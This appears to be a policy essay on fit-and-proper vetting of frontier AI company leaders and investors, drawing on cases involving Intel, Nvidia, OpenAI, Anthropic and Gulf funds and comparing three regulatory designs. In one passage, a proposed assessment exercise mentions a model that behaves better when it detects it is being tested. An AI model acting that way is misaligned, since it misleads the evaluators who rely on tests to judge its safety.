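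A higher threshold is sensible because federal law already requires anyone with more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares to disclose the stake, so New York would often be asking for public information. But Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic have no votes, so the federal rule doesn't cover them. Although Anthropic's prospectus disclosed both stakes, New York's rule would not reveal the buyer if either company sold its stake next year.

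### California, the European Union and China

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has no equivalent of the disclosure statement, as Davis Polk confirms. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including their internal governance, but sets no standard for the people who manage them. Unlike New York's act, it protects employees who report such risks. Whistleblowers may well be more useful than a list of shareholders for judging a company's leaders.

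The EU's AI Act likewise regulates models rather than the people in charge of them. Its accompanying code of practice goes a little further, but signing is voluntary and Meta refused. Companies that sign the safety chapter promise to define who oversees, manages and checks the most serious risks, from the board downwards, and to give those people enough money, staff and information. This resembles Britain's statements of responsibilities, except that no regulator approves the people named.

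Chinese law comes closest to vetting individuals, but mainly for security posts. Companies that offer generative AI to the public may need a security assessment and have to register their algorithms. The Cybersecurity Law requires operators of critical information infrastructure to run background checks on their head of security and on staff in key posts. Anyone the police punish for certain computer offences cannot hold such a post for five years, and a criminal conviction makes the ban permanent. An AI developer has to run the background checks only if the authorities treat its systems as critical, and neither rule requires a test of its chief executive's competence. The Communist Party also has informal influence over business leaders, but it publishes no criteria or decisions that outsiders could examine.

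### Lip-Bu Tan and Intel

On 7 August 2025, Trump wrote on social media that Lip-Bu Tan, the chief executive of the American chipmaker Intel, was "highly CONFLICTED" and had to resign immediately. Tan had been in the job for less than five months.

Trump's post gave no evidence, but some was already public. Reuters had reported in April that Tan had invested at least $200 million in Chinese companies, some with links to the military. Tan had also run Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, when it illegally exported products to a Chinese military university. Cadence had just agreed to plead guilty over those exports, but prosecutors did not charge Tan. Senator Tom Cotton had raised both matters in a letter to Intel's chair that week.

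An ordinary assessment could have dealt with this. A bank supervisor would have asked which Chinese investments Tan still held, required him to sell some as a condition of approval, and found out what he knew about the exports. If officials asked these questions in private, they did not publish the answers.

Trump had no legal power to dismiss Tan, and Intel's board supported Tan. Tan's only means of appeal was a private meeting with Trump, his accuser, at the White House on 11 August, after which Trump praised his career. On 22 August Intel agreed to sell the government about 10% of its shares for $8.9 billion, paid from grants Intel had already been promised. The government now loses money if doubts about Tan lower Intel's share price, so it has less reason to raise them again.

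### Jensen Huang's resignation and return

Jensen Huang co-founded Nvidia, whose chips train most frontier AI models. *Nvidia Founder Jensen Huang Resigns as President, CEO and Board Member* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Nvidia's board accepted his resignation on 11 November 2026 and gave no reason.

Twelve days later the board unanimously reinstated Huang. *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the board's chair had told investors only days before that it did not intend to reinstate him. NVIDIA said in its announcement that the board did so because, after a series of meetings, it was satisfied with his candour and his ability to lead the company, and because "input" from senior US officials had made it confident that he posed no risk to national security.

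An assessor would ask much the same questions about propriety, fitness and outside influence. But the evidence looks thin. The board did not wait for a committee of independent directors to finish investigating whether a foreign intelligence service had targeted Huang. The finance chief, Colette Kress, was already running the company and could have continued until the committee reported.

The board was under a lot of pressure. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) recounts that Trump publicly called for Huang's return the day before the vote. Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure the directors. Nvidia's shares rose by about 34% on the news, reflecting how much investors valued Huang. Directors can hardly ignore that, but it has no bearing on whether he is a security risk.

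Trump said the attorney general had confirmed that there was no evidence of unlawful conduct. That would not be enough to pass a fitness-and-propriety test. The FCA, for example, banned Jes Staley without accusing him of a crime. Trump's personal investments in Nvidia, which senators asked Huang about, are also a problem. American law bars most federal officials from deciding matters that affect their own investments, but it exempts the president.

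Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that he admitted he "did not volunteer" his affairs to the board, and added that the board had not asked him directly until recently. A yearly declaration that covered close personal ties to customers' staff might have revealed the relationship, or at least forced him to choose between disclosing it and lying. The Associated Press report carried by JC Post also mentions contradictory testimony from Nvidia's top lawyer, which the board's investigators will presumably want to resolve before they accept anyone's account.

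The senators tried to separate Huang's private life from his suitability for the job, somewhat as the FCA does. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), committee chair Tim Scott tells Huang that his moral failings are his own and that Congress is concerned with national security. Huang conceded that smugglers were probably getting computers with Nvidia's chips into China, but said the company had obeyed the export rules. A Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

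Nobody can appeal directly against the board's decision, but shareholders can vote against the directors, and one senator wants to subpoena them. According to Nolan, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, has reportedly opened a civil investigation into whether Nvidia misled investors. The company has since created a board committee for national security and export controls and is looking for a chief compliance officer, changes that would be useful whoever ran it.

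### Sam Altman's removal from OpenAI

Nvidia's board changed its mind under pressure from the president and investors, and OpenAI's board did so in 2023 under pressure from the company's staff.

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Sam Altman, a fellow director. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with the board, but gave no examples. Nearly all of the company's about 770 employees threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted him out left the board.

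OpenAI's board could dismiss Altman without anyone's permission and without having to prove anything. Helen Toner, a director at the time, later said that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's start-up fund. If so, the second omission was the kind a declaration of interests is meant to prevent.

OpenAI's new board had the law firm WilmerHale review Altman's dismissal. The firm examined more than 30,000 documents and attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than to worries about safety or finances. It found that the old directors had acted within their discretion, but without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI published only a summary, so outsiders can't check how WilmerHale weighed the evidence.

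In October 2025, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who had voted to remove Altman, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors. The memo accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. Most of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, then the head of technology. Sutskever acknowledged that he had not checked some of the claims with the other people involved.

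This testimony establishes what the directors had read, but not whether the accusations were true. The lawsuit was about OpenAI's departure from its nonprofit origins, so the court did not have to decide whether the board was right about Altman.

The directors may have had good grounds, since a board can't supervise a company if it can't rely on what the chief executive says. But their procedure was worse than the one the Irish tribunal condemned in AB's case. The Central Bank of Ireland at least interviewed AB and let him send a rebuttal. If OpenAI's directors had first put the memo's main claims to Altman and the witnesses, they would have had either a stronger case or a reason not to act, as well as something to show the staff.

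### Anthropic as a supply-chain risk

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic concerned the company's conditions for selling its models. Anthropic wanted assurances that the armed forces would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and in early 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a designation that can exclude a supplier from defence work.

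The US government used two laws against Anthropic, each with a different definition of risk. One covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, while the other refers to "any person". Challenges under the second law go straight to a federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to litigate in two courts.

In August 2026 a federal court in California found that the designation under the first law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September the appeals court upheld the other designation, two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and a month later the ruling still stood.

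The Pentagon has a legitimate concern that a supplier could change or switch off a model a commander depends on, in the middle of an operation, because the supplier disapproves. But every company that trains and updates models has that ability, so the ability alone doesn't distinguish Anthropic from its competitors. Anthropic differed by refusing to accept the Pentagon's terms. That refusal is a good reason to buy from another company, but a weaker reason to apply a label that Congress designed with saboteurs in mind.

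This is the only one of these cases in which judges examined the decision itself. Anthropic got written reasons and a dissent, which neither Tan nor Altman did. The process still was not vetting. The Pentagon did not find that anyone at Anthropic was dishonest or incompetent, and replacing the company's chief executive would not have changed the models and might not have changed the terms.

### Gulf money in AI developers

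In March 2024 the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold most of its roughly 8% stake in Anthropic. The largest buyer, which paid around $500 million, belonged to Mubadala, a state investment fund in Abu Dhabi. CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds. A bankruptcy judge approved the sale, but the judge's job was to get a fair price for FTX's creditors.

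So Anthropic did the vetting itself, under criteria it could change at any time. In July 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff in a memo leaked to Wired that the company would seek investment from the Gulf after all. He was unhappy about enriching authoritarian governments but thought it too hard to run a business on the principle that no bad person should benefit from its success. Qatar's state fund invested that September, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, followed in February 2026. MGX has also invested in OpenAI and in Musk's xAI.

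CFIUS, the committee that screens foreign investment in the United States, may not have been able to review these stakes. If an investment doesn't give the investor control, CFIUS can review it only if the investor gets something more than shares, such as a board seat, access to secret technical information or a say in important decisions. It generally can't review a fund that buys 1% of an AI developer and asks for none of these. CFIUS keeps its cases confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether it looked at any of the deals.

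The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States has also intervened at smaller companies. Bloomberg reported in 2023 that the committee had made a fund owned by Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, sell its shares in Rain AI, a chip start-up that Sam Altman had backed. Neither the committee nor the government explained why. An investor forced to sell has limited rights of appeal. Courts cannot review a president's decision to block a deal, but in 2014 an appeals court held that a Chinese-owned company was entitled to see and answer the unclassified evidence against it.

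CFIUS's review of Cerebras, another American maker of AI chips, delayed the company's stock market listing. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company that had worked with Chinese suppliers, wanted to increase its small stake in Cerebras. The two companies changed the deal so that G42 would receive non-voting shares, and CFIUS cleared it in March 2025. G42 still had influence as a customer, having supplied 87% of Cerebras's revenue in the first half of 2024.

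## Designing an assessment for frontier AI developers

Most proposals for regulating frontier AI focus on models, so they would have made little difference when officials and boards doubted Lip-Bu Tan, Jensen Huang or Sam Altman. A few would regulate the company as a whole, which comes closer to vetting the people who run it.

### What current proposals offer

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue for regulating the company instead of the model. Many rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, was almost certainly below the usual threshold, yet it beat many larger models at mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead cover any company that spends more than, say, $1 billion a year on developing advanced AI. This would include a rich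 start-up with no revenue, which New York's act does not cover.

The paper leaves open what a frontier AI developer would have to do. Its options range from publishing information to rules similar to nuclear regulation. It mentions a chief risk officer who reports to the board, and security clearances for staff, but doesn't endorse either. It does not propose vetting chief executives or investors.

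Continuous supervision would copy the way the Federal Reserve watches the largest American banks. In 2014 the Fed had a team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight biggest. These teams read regular reports, meet managers often and can demand almost any document. An AI supervisor with the same powers could read internal test results and ask managers why they were comfortable with a decision. It would learn a lot about a company's leaders without formally assessing them. The risk is that supervisors who see the same people every week come to share their point of view.

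Licensing is an older idea that has now returned to Congress. OpenAI supported it in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models even before internal use. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

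The bills in this comparison deal with models, evaluators and liability, but not with leaders or investors. The SAFE AI Act summary in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) doesn't mention them either. A model's licence would presumably stay valid even if a fraudster bought the company.

Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposes a standards body modelled on FINRA in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The body would test models for up to 30 days before release. Testing would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of selling in the US. The essay mentions people only in passing, listing "vetting key personnel" among the good practices the body would encourage companies to adopt. Hassabis does not define key personnel, but the phrase comes right after cybersecurity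 in his list, so he may be thinking of staff who could steal or sabotage a model. The essay does not discuss investors.

The Trump administration drafted an executive order to create a self-regulatory body for AI, but the order stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

Other AI leaders prefer different models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants something like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), while Sam Altman points to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Axios describes both proposals in terms of testing and certification, but the FAA also has rules for airline managers. It requires large airlines to fill five management posts, including a director of safety and a chief pilot, and sets minimum experience for four of them.

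### What FINRA does about people

FINRA goes further than the FAA. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains that FINRA licenses the people who sell securities and that its member firms fund it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees FINRA.

To register, a broker fills in a form about past jobs, convictions, customer complaints and bankruptcies, and gives fingerprints. The firm must verify the answers and investigate the applicant's character and experience. Brokers also take exams, and those who manage the business usually take more. When a broker leaves, the firm has 30 days to tell FINRA why.

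American securities law also bars some people from the industry unless they get special permission. It calls this "statutory disqualification". The grounds include:

- any felony conviction in the past ten years, and some lesser convictions for dishonesty
- a regulator's order barring the person from the industry
- a court order against working in securities
- a deliberately false statement in an application to a regulator.

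These bars are more flexible than the ones for pathogen laboratories. A firm can ask to employ a disqualified person, usually under a plan for closer supervision. FINRA then considers how serious and recent the offence was. If it refuses, the applicant can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

FINRA checks major owners too. A brokerage firm must apply at least 30 days before anyone acquires 25% or more of its equity. The deal can close before FINRA decides, but FINRA can restrict the firm's business in the meantime.

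An AI regulator could copy the list of disqualifications almost unchanged, because a fraud conviction means much the same in any industry. Exams would be harder to copy, since nobody knows what they should test, and brokers' exam scores did not help FINRA's economists predict who would harm customers. Copying the 25% threshold would be a mistake, since it would miss the invented AI company's investment vehicle and, because it counts equity instead of votes, both founders.

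The law also limits what a private body can do. In 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because the court thought a private body probably can't exercise that much government power unsupervised. A private AI standards body would probably need a government agency to review its decision before it could remove a chief executive.

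### The case for vetting AI leaders

Vetting would involve very few people. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American firms at the frontier. If ten firms each had eight senior managers and a fifth of the posts changed hands every year, a regulator would assess 16 new leaders a year, while the FCA handles thousands. Even at 2,000 hours each, the assumed length of a long Nevada casino investigation, the work would occupy only about 18 full-time investigators. The first round would be harder because the regulator would have to assess all 80 leaders at once.

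These leaders also have unusually wide discretion. Regulations set how often an airline must inspect an engine, but the chief executive of an American AI company can largely decide how long to test a model, how many people work on safety and which of their warnings to act on. Most companies have published safety frameworks that limit these choices, but they wrote the frameworks themselves.

Some important decisions never show up in a test of a model. Suppose a company uses a new model in March to write the code that trains its successor, but outside testers don't see the new model until September. By then, a flaw in the new model may have reached the successor. The SAFE AI Act would help by having evaluators test models before internal use. But Ball and Ramakrishnan give other examples that no model test would catch. A developer might guard a dangerous technical secret so badly that a foreign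 government steals it, or secretly abolish the internal body meant to prevent such failures.

These arguments support regulating the company, which a regulator could do without vetting anyone. For instance, it could forbid a company to close its safety committee without permission, much as a British nuclear plant must assess staff cuts in advance. The argument for also vetting leaders is the same as in other industries, but it is stronger here because few people outside these companies could tell whether a report on a secret training run was complete.

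### Objections to vetting AI leaders

There is no consensus on what makes a person competent to run a frontier AI developer. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy) points out that there is no settled science even for assessing the models. If a regulator required ten years of relevant experience, as the ECB does of bank chief executives, most candidates would need to have gained it at the same few companies.

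A regulator could still set a modest standard for each post, as the FAA does. For example, it might require a head of safety to have spent three years running model evaluations. A candidate for chief executive could go through a simulated launch in which a rival is about to release first and a test result suggests that the model behaves better when it detects a test. The assessor would see whether the candidate understood the result and how they responded. This exercise would identify serious ignorance like Paul Flowers's, but it couldn't rank the candidates who passed. Honesty is easier to assess, because the FCA's questions about past conduct would work just as well for AI.

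Political abuse is a more serious problem. *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026) argues that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve has answered to the White House since the Supreme Court decided Trump v. Slaughter in June. The advocacy group ARI (2026) says the administration already holds back new models regularly, under criteria it has not specified. If officials could also reject a company's chief executive, they could punish the company for refusing a military contract or supporting a candidate the administration opposes.

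The usual safeguards are a closed list of grounds, written reasons, a deadline and an appeal to a court. They would stop an official from rejecting someone for a bad joke about the president, but would do less to stop one who goes looking for a permitted ground. Finding one is easy in an industry where nearly every leader has some conflict of interest. When Trump attacked Tan, for example, he cited a real conflict.

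Gadinis would put standards in the hands of an independent board, like the one that writes international accounting rules. A group of securities regulators can veto appointments to the accounting board but has no other power over it. For vetting, a similar board could write the criteria and a separate body could apply them. This would make abuse easier to spot, although someone would still have to decide each case. Creating an independent board could also take too long. The accounting board began in 1973 as a body run by the profession and became independent only in 2001.

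States could make the decision instead. The president can't dismiss the head of New York's Department of Financial Services, and the three bills compared by Hashim and colleagues would leave stronger state laws in place. But a Senate draft from September would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Governors also have friends and enemies, so moving the decision to a state would expose it to the governor's politics instead of the president's.

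Founders present a different difficulty. Anthropic's founders hold just over half of the general vote, and OpenAI's staff nearly left with Altman. Refusing to approve such a person might destroy the company, and because everyone would know this, the regulator would be tempted to approve nearly any founder.

The regulator might be able to limit the founder's powers instead. It could require an independent chair, or a head of safety whom the founder can't dismiss without the board's consent. But if the founder controls the votes, they also choose the board, so the regulator would have to restrict those votes as well. If the founder had to leave, the regulator could allow a transition, as the Department of Transportation did when it gave Virgin America six months to replace Fred Reid.

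Vetting could also protect large companies from smaller competitors. Axios reports that critics have this fear about safety rules in general, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have the lawyers and staff to handle a complex process and start-ups don't. Vetting only companies above a high spending threshold would address most of the cost problem. At $300,000 per investigation, vetting eight leaders would cost $2.4 million, or 0.24% of the annual spending of a company that had just reached $1 billion a year.

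New companies whose products resemble those of established developers have good reason to worry about who assesses them. Nguyen and colleagues note that expertise has increasingly moved into private companies. An official judging a new company's head of research may have come from that company's biggest competitor and hope to return there. FINRA gives public representatives a majority on its board to limit the industry's influence, but Nguyen and colleagues warn that public representatives can develop conflicts too. An AI regulator would need to ban its staff from judging companies they used to compete with, and require a waiting period before they could join a company they had assessed.

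The last objection is that companies would move abroad. A regulator could reduce the incentive by making vetting a condition of selling in its market. Hassabis would likewise apply his tests to frontier models whatever their country of origin. A company that moved from California to Singapore would then face the same assessment if it wanted American customers. This works for the US, which has a large market, but a small country that tried it alone might lose the company. It also doesn't affect a developer that gives its model away for anyone to download, because that developer doesn't need customers. An individual who failed the assessment could still work for a foreign developer.

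### Three possible designs

The designs below all cover companies that spend more than $1 billion a year developing advanced AI, including spending by companies under common control. They also all count indirect stakes as the Federal Reserve does. Any difference in their results therefore comes from the design.

| | Disclosure only | Fixed bars with notification | Full pre-approval |
|---|---|---|---|
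| Scope | Senior managers, directors, investors with 5%, suppliers and lenders above 10% of spending or debt | Senior managers, directors, investors with 10% | As for fixed bars, plus anyone with significant influence, including through a contract |
| Criteria | The statement must be true and complete | Convictions, bans, lies to regulators, sanctions; the firm judges everything else | Honesty, competence, time, incentives, source of money, foreign control |
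| Decision-maker | Nobody approves anyone | The firm, but the regulator enforces the bars and can remove people | The regulator, in advance |
| Appeal | To a court, against a penalty | To a tribunal, over a bar or a removal | To a tribunal that can approve the person itself |
| Likely failure | Everyone sees the problem and nobody acts | Someone who was never caught gets through | Officials delay, give in to politics or dare not refuse a founder |

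Disclosure would add leaders, suppliers and lenders to New York's list of owners, and would publish it. Unlike New York's rules, the requirements would have to stay as strict after a company went public, and the penalty would have to be large enough to deter violations. Disclosure would need only a small office, whose officials would have little power to abuse. But it relies on people to report facts about themselves, and some may not. Jensen Huang's security clearance already required him to report close foreign ties, and Hashim and colleagues say he testified that he had not told the government about his affair.

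Fixed bars with notification would combine FINRA's disqualifications with Britain's statements of responsibilities. For AI developers, these statements would cover tasks such as protecting models from theft or deciding when to stop a training run. The regulator could remove someone later, but only for a serious failure in a task assigned to them in the statement. Criminal charges would not disqualify anyone without a conviction, so that prosecutors could not remove a chief executive just by bringing charges.

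Someone would need to check the named responsibilities, because a company could name a junior executive as responsible for every unpleasant task. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. These auditors could ask the named person to show when they last used their authority.

Full pre-approval would use the deadline from European bank supervision and its higher thresholds at which investors must apply again. A deputy could fill an unexpected vacancy while the regulator decided. On appeal, the tribunal could itself approve the candidate, which British and Irish tribunals can't do.

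Existing leaders would need approval too, within perhaps two years. Exempting them would avoid a confrontation with the founders but would leave out the people with the most power.

### How the designs would treat the invented company

In the hypothetical AI company, each of the two founders has 26.3% of the votes. One is the chief executive, who misled the auditors in an earlier job and resigned quietly. The other has no position at the company, was convicted of fraud six years ago, and phones the head of research with instructions every evening. A foreign state fund owns 40% of the investment vehicle and so counts as holding the vehicle's whole 20% stake in the company. The main supplier, a cloud provider, owns no shares but receives $4 billion of the $10 billion the company spends each year.

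| | Disclosure only | Fixed bars with notification | Full pre-approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Episode with the auditors stays secret | Probably passes | Regulator may find out and can refuse |
| Convicted founder | Conviction is public; keeps the votes | Loses most of the votes | Loses the votes and may face limits on contact with staff |
| State fund | Appears on the list | Allowed or barred, depending on the country | Allowed with limits, or refused |
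| Cloud provider | Appears on the list | Not covered | Covered only if its contract gives it significant influence |

The designs differ most in how they handle the chief executive. Disclosure reveals convictions and official findings, and the chief executive has neither. Under notification, the board might get an honest reference from the old employer, but the founders elect the board, so it has a strong incentive to accept a good explanation. A regulator with pre-approval powers could demand the employer's files and ask the chief executive about them, but this would also fail if the employer kept no record.

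The convicted founder is barred under both of the stricter designs and must get below 10% of the votes. If the founder converts all 5 million special shares into ordinary ones, the founder's share falls to 3.4%, but the total also falls from 190 million votes to 145 million. The founders together lose their majority, while the chief executive's own share rises to 34.5% even though the chief executive has bought nothing. Pre-approval would require a new assessment of the chief executive for crossing 30%, but fixed bars would not, because the chief executive has no conviction.

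None of this stops the phone calls. The regulator could forbid them as a condition of pre-approval, and the head of research would then risk losing their own approval by taking instructions, but the regulator would still need somebody to report the calls.

Fixed bars are too blunt for the state fund. If its government is on the list of barred countries, the fund must sell its stake even if it has never asked for anything. If its government isn't listed, the fund can keep its stake and ask for a board seat and a tour of the data centres. Pre-approval would allow a middle option, such as a mitigation agreement that denies the fund a director and access to technical secrets, and has a trustee vote its shares. Disclosure would at least let customers and other governments know that the fund had invested, which matters if it uses a Cayman Islands vehicle with an uninformative name.

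Disclosure, the weakest design, covers the cloud provider most reliably, because the provider receives 40% of the company's spending and the threshold is 10%. Fixed bars do not cover the provider, since they apply only to leaders and investors, though a named senior manager would have to answer for the company's dependence on one supplier. Pre-approval covers the provider only if the contract gives it significant influence, for example by letting it cut off computing power if it objects to a change of plan. Refusing approval would then stop the company's work, so the regulator would do better to require a change to the contract, such as a year's notice before any cut-off.
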